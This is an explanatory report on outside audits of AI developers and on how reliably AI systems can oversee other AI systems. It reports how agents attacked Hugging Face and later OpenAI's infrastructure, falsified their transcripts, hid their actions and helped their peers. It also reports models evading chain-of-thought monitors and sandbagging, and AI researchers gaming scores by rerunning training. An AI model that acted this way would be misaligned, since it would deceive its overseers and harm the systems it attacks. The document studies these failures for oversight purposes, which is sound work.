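Developers have real reasons to limit access. A model's output probabilities alone can reveal details of its size and design. An auditor who can retrain a model and study its filters learns how to defeat them, and a leak would give criminals that knowledge. Auditors who work for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues also point out that supervising outsiders takes staff time and that a long evaluation can disrupt a release.

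They consider leaks unlikely and think that precautions from other industries would deal with most of the risk. Auditors can work on the company's premises and devices, using temporary accounts that record what they open. A company can also divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything. These measures seem adequate for documents and transcripts. Weights are a harder case because a single theft can't be undone, so developers have a good argument for keeping them on their own machines and letting auditors run tests there.

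Auditors have the stronger case when they ask for chains of thought, unfiltered versions of the model and permission to retrain it, because the experiments show that audits can miss serious problems without them. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has shared reasoning traces with METR and Apollo when it considers them necessary for the test. But a developer that decides what is necessary can withhold anything embarrassing, and outsiders can't easily tell a real trade secret from an excuse. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent mediators settle disputes over access quickly. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do.

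## Who the auditors are, who pays them and what they may publish

A company can decline to invite back an auditor who counts a refusal against it. That gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, even if nobody offers a bribe or makes a threat. An auditor is independent to the extent that it has nothing to gain or lose from what it finds, and five questions help to test this:

- Who selects the auditor?
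- Who pays it?
- Who decides what it examines?
- Who controls what it publishes?
- Does it have other business with the developer?

A developer that selects its own auditor can pick the one most likely to go easy on it, without having to influence anyone. If it also sets the audit's scope, it can get a truthful report that leaves out the worst problem. An auditor that does badly on all five tests may still write an accurate report, but outsiders have to trust the auditor's word instead of the developer's.

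*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum about auditors who work inside AI companies, says that frontier developers should not own or govern the auditors' organisations or have other significant commercial business with them. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on what they find, though a flat fee seems to be acceptable. The payment condition is in some tension with the proposal in *Both eyes open* to withhold money from private regulators that miss unsafe behaviour, although that proposal would penalise auditors for mistakes rather than reward them for favourable findings.

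### The Hugging Face investigation

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. Ryan Greenblatt joined them from Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI.

OpenAI chose the dates the auditors could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. A yes would shift some of the blame from the models to the test, but the question was fair because some of the tasks were impossible.

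The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. They also had to leave out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thinks the break-in is probably more informative about how serious the incident was, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

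The investigators' first visit was supposed to be the only one. They spent two days working from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice. They received a much fuller set of 1,196 transcripts only on the third visit. Until then, they had thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing on the message board, was a stage of some project, but it was usually the name of an agent that was organising much of the work. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, but it could have refused them, and the public account would then have been less complete and partly wrong.

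METR took no fee, as is its usual policy, but OpenAI supplied the computing credits for free. The agreement allowed METR to describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, and OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public. For example, OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought to thirty, whereas METR's private report had more than a hundred. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

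The published report begins by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text says so. Readers can't see what is missing, but they learn whether the investigators think it matters. In an unusually candid footnote, METR explains that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents. It says these concerns affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though it stands by its substantive claims. An investigator with no future access to lose might therefore have written a harsher report from the same evidence.

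### The summer pilot

METR and Redwood also tried a different arrangement at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, each had one researcher there reviewing the system that monitors the company's agents. CNA reports that they could study internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and they had to use OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

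METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which the company could remove sensitive information. This time they had no independent right to disclose the redactions, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI removed a trivial detail or an important finding. They said they expected more transparency in future.

Earlier in the year, METR had used a compromise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It wrote a private report for each participating developer, and the developers approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR itself then wrote the public report, including the conclusions.

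### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's four outside assessors have different jobs. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models might work covertly against their developers. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge whether OpenAI's own tests would catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking. METR can set its own priorities, within agreed limits, when it examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of what it learns.

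Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read raw chains of thought and many transcripts. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. But Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so a refusal could at least embarrass the company. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

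Apollo's access to people is more restricted. It may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, Boise State Public Radio reports. Many engineers who wanted to tell Apollo that a manager had rushed an important test would probably keep quiet, because OpenAI would find out before they could explain.

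Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way. The rule has some merit because an employee may be misinformed and a single remark is weak evidence. It works well enough for a claim Apollo could check against logs, such as "the monitor was off in June", but badly for a claim that managers pressured a safety team, since there may be no document to confirm it. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

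OpenAI can redact confidential material from the reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. thezvi notes that OpenAI has agreed not to redact Apollo's findings just because they are unfavourable. Both Apollo and Transluce can tell readers how redactions affected their work. Transluce also agreed not to publish any results about internal-only models. The attack on Hugging Face involved such a model. If Transluce finds a similar danger in another one, the Safety and Security Committee will read about it in the unredacted report, but the public will not.

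Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing, devices and workspace. Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI is more complicated. thezvi cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its autonomy, but it might still reasonably expect further interest from OpenAI, the company it assesses. thezvi also thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

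### Anthropic and Faculty

In September 2026, Anthropic named Accenture, a commercial consultancy, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and Anthropic will fund the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture were already partners, having announced a joint business group in December 2025.

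This looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the AI Evaluator Forum's letter rules out. If the joint group earns money by helping clients use Anthropic's models, a critical report that made those clients nervous would reduce Accenture's income. Faculty's staff may be honest, but their parent company has a stake in the result. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs, which would remove this problem.

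Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". In October the company told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. But it reserves the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports until it has established a working relationship with them. If Anthropic counts Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as a new firm, Faculty will have less freedom to publish than the earlier non-profit evaluators.

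Even those non-profits have accepted some involvement by Anthropic. METR was not paid to assess Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit the public summary, and METR approved the final text.

On the five tests, three of the arrangements compare like this:

| | Hugging Face investigation | Transluce at OpenAI | Faculty at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selection** | OpenAI invited METR and Redwood | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Anthropic |
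| **Payment** | No fee; free computing credits | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | Anthropic pays |
| **Scope** | Seven agreed questions; OpenAI set the dates | Agreed in advance; OpenAI rules on further requests | Still open when Anthropic announced its choice |
| **Publication** | Investigators write; OpenAI can redact | Transluce writes; OpenAI can redact; nothing on internal-only models | Anthropic claims a right to approve reports by new evaluators |
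| **Other business** | Other assessments at OpenAI | Second assessment planned for early 2027 | Joint business group with Accenture |

The non-profits do much better than Faculty on payment and commercial ties, but no better on selection, because in each case the developer decided who got access.

### What the companies had promised

Anthropic said its evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so that they could watch training and talk to staff. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to follow Anthropic's example and give assessors "employee-like access". OpenAI employees can read the internal Slack, talk to colleagues without asking permission and stay for years. The November assessors can do none of these things, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

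OpenAI replies that the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging its safety claims. This is a reasonable defence of the agreements but not of the pledge, because an assessor with a narrow task sees only what somebody thought relevant in advance. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, but still considers it good news that the company voluntarily gave the assessors access.

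The agreement with METR is also narrower than METR wanted. In October, METR proposed an alignment assessment, a study of whether a developer's models act as the developer intends. The assessment would have surveyed misbehaviour broadly, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. METR may learn a lot from the single run it got, but it won't be able to tell whether any problem it finds is typical of the company's models or peculiar to this one.

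OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and expects to deepen them. It presents them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary document that several developers signed in September. The accord does not specify how independent reviews should work. Transluce's planned second assessment, with access to more models, will be an early sign of whether OpenAI is serious about deepening the agreements.

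### The dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, at about the time it was negotiating with the assessors. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company.

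The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership on 8 October, about a week after they lost their jobs. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes posts in which he said he believed he was really fired for spending months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied this, and Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

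OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the letter described and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They did not say what the three had done. They agreed with the letter that developers should preserve their ability to monitor models, and said OpenAI was still committed to outside assessors.

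Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and it may have legal reasons for not giving details. But a company that wanted to get rid of critics could make the same statement. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi observes that most commentators outside OpenAI believed the researchers, which probably reflects the company's reputation more than any evidence about this case.

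The effect on auditing is much the same whoever is right. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't know what is safe to tell an assessor, and will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a rule on what staff may share with assessors and who can approve exceptions. The rule would also make real leaks easier to identify.

### Trade secrets and missing standards

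The companies worry that evaluators will take valuable information to their rivals. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having their own staff watch embedded evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. An observer might prevent a leak, but would also hear everything an employee told the evaluator. A ban on working for two labs at once could make evaluators hard to find, because few organisations can do this work. METR, for example, investigated the Hugging Face attack and has since begun looking into incidents at Anthropic.

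The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, the details of a grader may explain why a model learned to cheat, but a developer can honestly call them confidential and so keep the explanation from the public. On 5 October, according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI and Anthropic were both still seeking strict control over publications, though Anthropic's position seemed to have softened three days later. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

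Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, doesn't accept secrecy as a reason to deny auditors access. She says safety assessors already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. Her comparison shows that outsiders can examine secret designs. It is less helpful for deciding what auditors may publish, since an aircraft inspector can report to a regulator without showing the design to the public.

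OpenAI also argues that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet. This is largely true, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes how the lack of uniform rules leaves evaluators with little bargaining power. The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to fill the gap with AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI, so readers can compare them with a common list.

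Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the developer, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. He imagines an evaluator who helped found the company he is assessing. His sister still works there, their father invested in it, and the father's charity funds the evaluation. Halfway through the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

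Rules could prevent most of these conflicts of interest. The forum could require a gap of a year or two between working for a developer and evaluating it, and forbid evaluators from discussing jobs with a company while they assess it. Strict rules would shrink the pool of evaluators, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. They may still be worth applying to the person who leads an audit, if not to everyone on the team.

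Donor money is harder to deal with. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and says the forum's members have substantial ties to the industry through billionaires and their foundations. An evaluator that refuses a developer's fee can therefore still depend on people who profit when the developer does. If evaluators disclosed their donors' stakes, readers could at least discount their reports accordingly.

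He also argues that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. METR's footnote about the Hugging Face report suggests that his concern is justified. Disclosure won't fix this as long as the developer chooses the next evaluator. The European Commission's AI Office may eventually set firmer requirements. It asked experts for advice on evaluators' independence in its *Call for participants* (2026) and has since published a report on the workshop.

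### How the law protects financial auditors

Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, and this has gone badly wrong. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which companies still pay for their audits but their managers have less influence over the auditors.

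In a company listed on an American stock exchange, a committee of independent directors must now appoint the auditor, set its fee and oversee its work. The auditor may not provide the company with certain other services, such as bookkeeping or designing its financial systems. It is illegal for executives to mislead the auditor, and a public board inspects audit firms. Managers can't quietly switch to a more lenient auditor, because securities rules require the company to announce the change and disclose any recent disagreements with the old auditor, which must then state whether it agrees with the company's account.

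Developers could adopt some of this without waiting for a law. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is due to receive Transluce's full findings, and the company could also let it choose the assessors. The committee's independence from management would then be very important. Developers could also promise to explain publicly whenever they end an assessor's access, and to let the assessor respond. But a company can drop a promise when it becomes inconvenient, so many people want audits to be compulsory.

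Accountants also have detailed standards that define what an auditor is vouching for, which rules about independence can't supply. Investors can therefore use a financial audit opinion even though it is short and reveals few secrets. No comparable standard defines a safe training run. An AI auditor has to show its evidence to persuade anyone, so each redaction hurts the reader more than it would in a company's accounts.

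## How reliably AI systems can oversee other AI systems

People alone can't read enough to find the evidence an audit needs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and the roughly 1,300 transcripts that outside investigators reviewed often ran to many millions of tokens each, according to METR. Even if the transcripts averaged only 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each and about 65 working years for all of them, while the three investigators had six days.

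They had AI agents do most of the reading, and by their last visit OpenAI let the agents process up to 400 million tokens a minute. Speed was then a much smaller problem than knowing which of the agents' conclusions to believe.

### Four jobs for an AI overseer

An AI overseer can watch a model in use, grade it during training, audit it afterwards or repair its faults. A mistake has different consequences in each job:

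| Job | What the overseer does | What happens if it misses a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Reads a model's actions, and often its reasoning, and alerts staff or blocks the action | A harmful action goes ahead |
| Grader | Scores the model's attempts during reinforcement learning | The model learns to repeat the fault |
| Auditor | Tests the trained model for bad habits | The developer releases a faulty model |
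| Researcher | Designs and tests extra training to remove a known fault | The fault remains while the test scores improve |

OpenAI already monitors its models whenever staff use them with tools. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model in September 2026, adds that the monitors page people who can stop the work and that a similar system covers public use.

A grader probably needs to be more reliable than a monitor. If a monitor overlooks one bad action, the damage may end there, but a grader's mistake can compound as training goes on.

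### How many alarms are real

Recall and the false alarm rate measure an overseer's reliability. Recall is the share of harmful transcripts it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless transcripts it flags.

Suppose that 100 out of a million transcripts are harmful, and that an overseer has 90% recall and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 of the harmful transcripts and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Of the 1,090 flags, only about one in twelve is real. Changing either number gives quite different results:

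| Recall | False alarm rate | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 33% |

If a person needs an hour to judge each flag, 1,090 flags take 27 weeks of full-time work. Staff who find that eleven out of twelve flags are false alarms may also start to dismiss flags too quickly. A developer can reduce false alarms by making the overseer less sensitive, but the overseer will then miss more harmful transcripts.

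The Hugging Face investigators had this problem on a small scale. Some agents had set up automatic signals to report to the message board when the scorer collected their work. A search for these signals returned 351 entries, most of which METR expects are false positives.

The 10 harmful transcripts that the overseer misses will probably come disproportionately from agents that concealed what they did, because open misbehaviour is easy to catch. An overseer with 90% recall on careless misbehaviour could have much lower recall on concealed misbehaviour, which matters most.

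### When two overseers miss the same thing

Adding a second overseer seems an obvious improvement. How much it helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each misses a share q of harmful transcripts, the chance that both miss the same one is

q² + ρq(1 − q),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At ρ = 0 the misses are independent, and at ρ = 1 the overseers always miss the same transcripts. For two overseers that each miss 10%:

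| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that both miss | Missed out of 100 harmful transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 1 |
| 0.5 (half correlated) | 5.5% | 5 or 6 |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 10 |

A developer that assumes the two overseers are independent when their true correlation is 0.5 will expect to miss one harmful transcript but will miss five or six. The second overseer also adds false alarms, which roughly double to 2,000 if the two are independent and staff review everything that either one flags.

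A developer can estimate ρ by testing the overseers on transcripts it already knows are harmful. If each overseer misses 100 out of 1,000 and 40 of those misses are shared, the joint miss rate is 4%, and ρ = (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about one third.

Two copies of the same model with the same instructions will probably have a high ρ, because they learned from the same data and have the same blind spots. But developers and investigators often use a model to check itself. In the Hugging Face investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the transcripts and was also the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation.

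### Debate and related schemes

An overseer may have to judge work by a model more capable than itself. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed debate as one way to do this. Two capable AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, who may be a person, decides which is right. The judge doesn't have to work out the answer alone, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

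Suppose two debaters have each counted the harmful transcripts in a set of a million. Debater A says there are 100 and debater B says 90. The judge asks both to divide their totals between the two halves of the set. Since their totals differ, their counts must also differ for at least one half. The judge picks a half where they differ and asks both to divide their counts for it in the same way. After 20 rounds, a single transcript is left that one debater calls harmful and the other calls harmless. The judge can settle the dispute by reading that one transcript instead of a million.

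Experiments on reading comprehension give some support to the idea that debate between AI models can help a judge who knows less than they do. Judges who had not read a story chose the right answer to a question about it more often after two models that had read the story debated the answer.

Counting is unusually well suited to debate, though, because a total always divides into parts. Whether a message is harmful can depend on much earlier events, and the Hugging Face investigators found the agents' messages hard to interpret without a lot of context. A debater may also know that a long argument is wrong but be unable to identify the faulty step, and a weak judge may prefer the more persuasive debater even if that debater is wrong.

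Debate also fails if the debaters don't disagree. If their errors are correlated, both may make the same mistake, and neither will point it out to the judge. They might also cooperate. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were generally inclined to help their "peers", even when doing so didn't help with their own task. A developer that has two copies of such a model debate each other can't assume that they will act as opponents.

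Simpler schemes also rely on the principle that checking an argument can be easier than producing one. One model can criticise another's work, so that a person only has to decide whether the criticism is right. A developer can also divide a hard question into parts that a weaker model can answer. In the Hugging Face investigation, Greenblatt and his colleagues tried to make their analysis agents write out each argument and its evidence clearly enough for a person to check. They managed this for the most important claims, but the agents wrote well over a thousand pages.

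### Reading a model's reasoning

A monitor that sees only a model's actions may not be able to tell an honest mistake from a deliberate one. The model's chain of thought can help. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, explains that written reasoning may contain things that training penalises in a model's answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Around forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere signed the paper, according to TNW (2026).

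Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitoring can fail because the model leaves out relevant information, or because the monitor can't understand what the model wrote. The reasoning doesn't have to include every step. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. A monitor that knows this fact can still follow the calculation.

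OpenAI measures monitorability with a score called g-mean²:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false alarm rate).

A monitor that flags everything or flags nothing scores 0. The overseer with 90% recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate would score about 0.9, but if only one in 10,000 transcripts were harmful, eleven out of twelve of its flags would be false. A high score therefore doesn't mean staff could handle all the alarms.

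OpenAI's tests are of three kinds. Some check whether the monitor can tell how a model solved a problem, such as a competition mathematics question. Others check whether it notices a property of the result, for example that the model cheated on an impossible coding task. Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. The size of the effect is

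TE = p₁ − p₀,

where p₁ is how often the behaviour occurs with the change and p₀ how often it occurs without it. OpenAI samples the model 30 times each way.

Chance can easily produce a small effect. If a model answers wrongly 14 times out of 30 without a hint and 16 times with it, the hint may have done nothing, in which case the reasoning will contain no sign of its influence for a monitor to find. OpenAI originally kept every question with a positive effect, so its monitor was marked down for failing to detect influences that did not exist. In one reinforcement learning run, monitorability on a sandbagging test seemed to fall late in training, but Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether a question shows a real effect and the other 40% to measure the monitor.

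OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) was fairly reassuring. It found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning had not reduced monitorability by much. Before Astra, OpenAI also thought it unlikely that models had enough control over their reasoning to pose a major risk to monitoring.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told the models to do badly on purpose and hide it, a monitor that read only their reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's cases on one test, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a further finding that monitorability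 was significantly lower even for monitors that saw the full context, including the model's actions.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested some of the underlying abilities, and the system card includes its results. Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, up from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also complete much longer mathematics tasks without writing any reasoning. The institute estimated that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks 30.9 minutes long, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had limited time and didn't test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. But the results agree with OpenAI's, so this decline is probably not another measurement error.

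OpenAI points out that its findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra seems better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the number of flags depends on the monitor's recall as well as the model's behaviour, so halving the recall would also halve the flags if behaviour stayed the same. Other tests measured Astra's actions directly and found that it rarely attacked a decoy system unless OpenAI told it to. Astra's behaviour probably did improve, but the flags alone can't show by how much.

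OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals complex reasoning inside ordinary text. For example, Astra could not secretly solve hard mathematics problems while doing other work. A monitor should therefore still be able to catch plans that need a lot of thought, but this protection weakens as models become able to do more without writing anything down.

The reason for the decline is disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a more efficient design, called recurrent depth, in which part of the reasoning is not in natural language. Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers accused the publication that broke the story of causing undue alarm. According to TNW, Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". His worry makes sense whether or not the reporting was accurate, because rivals have a reason to make their models' reasoning harder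 to read if they believe OpenAI gained an advantage by doing so.

### AI auditors

*AuditBench* tested an AI agent on models that each had a planted hidden behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool. Its misses are almost certainly not independent, because an agent that overlooks a behaviour once may overlook it again for the same reason. If they were independent, a 35.5% success rate would leave less than a 0.1% chance of missing a behaviour all 16 times.

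The agent could also make ten guesses in each attempt, so a successful audit may have included nine wrong guesses. The researchers knew which guess was right because they had planted the behaviour, but an auditor of a real model would have to check all ten.

Faults that nobody planted can be harder to find. After its models hacked real systems during tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These should help with similar cases, but Anthropic still finds it difficult to identify the most worrying behaviour before release.

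The Hugging Face investigators described their AI agents' mistakes in unusual detail. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-sounding description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so it may have made the attackers seem better-intentioned than they were.

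The first search for deception missed that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. A later one found 96 transcripts with such changes but missed several others, including one by the agent that had started the message board. Estimates also depended heavily on the definition used. Under a narrow definition, about 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and also counted some other forms of tampering, were around 50%.

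METR believes that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Mother Jones quotes the investigators as saying that AI agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The investigators also can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied in some of its analysis, although they didn't notice it doing so.

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, thinks the difficulty of overseeing AI agents is growing faster than AI's ability to help. The analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they studied, but each could read only a tiny part of the data, and the investigators missed key parts of the story until almost the end. This is one expert's impression from one incident, but he also lists several reasons why future incidents may be harder to investigate. In this one, for example, the agents reasoned in natural language,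 and he had no strong reason to expect the analysis agents to sabotage the work.

Checking agents one at a time may not be enough when they work together. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

### AI researchers that repair faults

An overseer can also try to repair the faults that others find. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that does this with little human help. The agent reduced faults such as political bias and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) applied the idea to scalable oversight, the study of how to align AI that is smarter than people. Its agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision and outperformed human researchers.

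A larger experiment followed in August 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes how AI agents were given ten faults to repair, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, and use it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents could see one another's scores and code.

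The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

If a model's score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the method has closed half of the gap. The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, and their overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each test. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one test and 5% on another scores √(0.8 × 0.05) = 0.2, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.425. The geometric mean therefore discourages an agent from doing very well on one test and neglecting the rest.

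The best methods also reduced each of the ten faults on a test that the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the AI researchers closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. This comparison favours the AI because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop their ideas but couldn't test and improve them, while the AI result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct comparison. They also gave some AI researchers a human idea to start from, which made little difference to the results.

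Anthropic says in its summary that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it clearly lowered a capability score, and with their sample sizes a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chance could explain any one of these drops, but probably not a decline in all ten cases.

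The AI researchers sometimes cheated. Reviewers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, mostly because an agent had rerun the same training hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the researchers ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the same model approved their code beforehand and confirmed the suspected cases afterwards. If it failed to recognise half of its own cheating, the true number would be about 78. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

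They also tried using a slightly weaker model to improve the alignment of a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. If the method proves reliable, a trusted older model could help fix alignment problems in its successors.

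All of this depends on having a good test for the fault. An AI researcher cannot track progress on a fault that is unknown or too rare to measure, and when Chen and colleagues let agents train against a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. AI researchers therefore seem ready to help with well-understood faults, but auditors still have to find the rest.

### How to check an overseer

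The most direct way to check an overseer is to plant faults for it to find. A developer can mix 100 transcripts known to be harmful into the ordinary ones without telling the overseer, then count how many it flags. If it flags 90, its true recall on similar transcripts is probably between about 83% and 94%. A larger test would narrow that range but wouldn't measure how well the overseer detects other kinds of harm.

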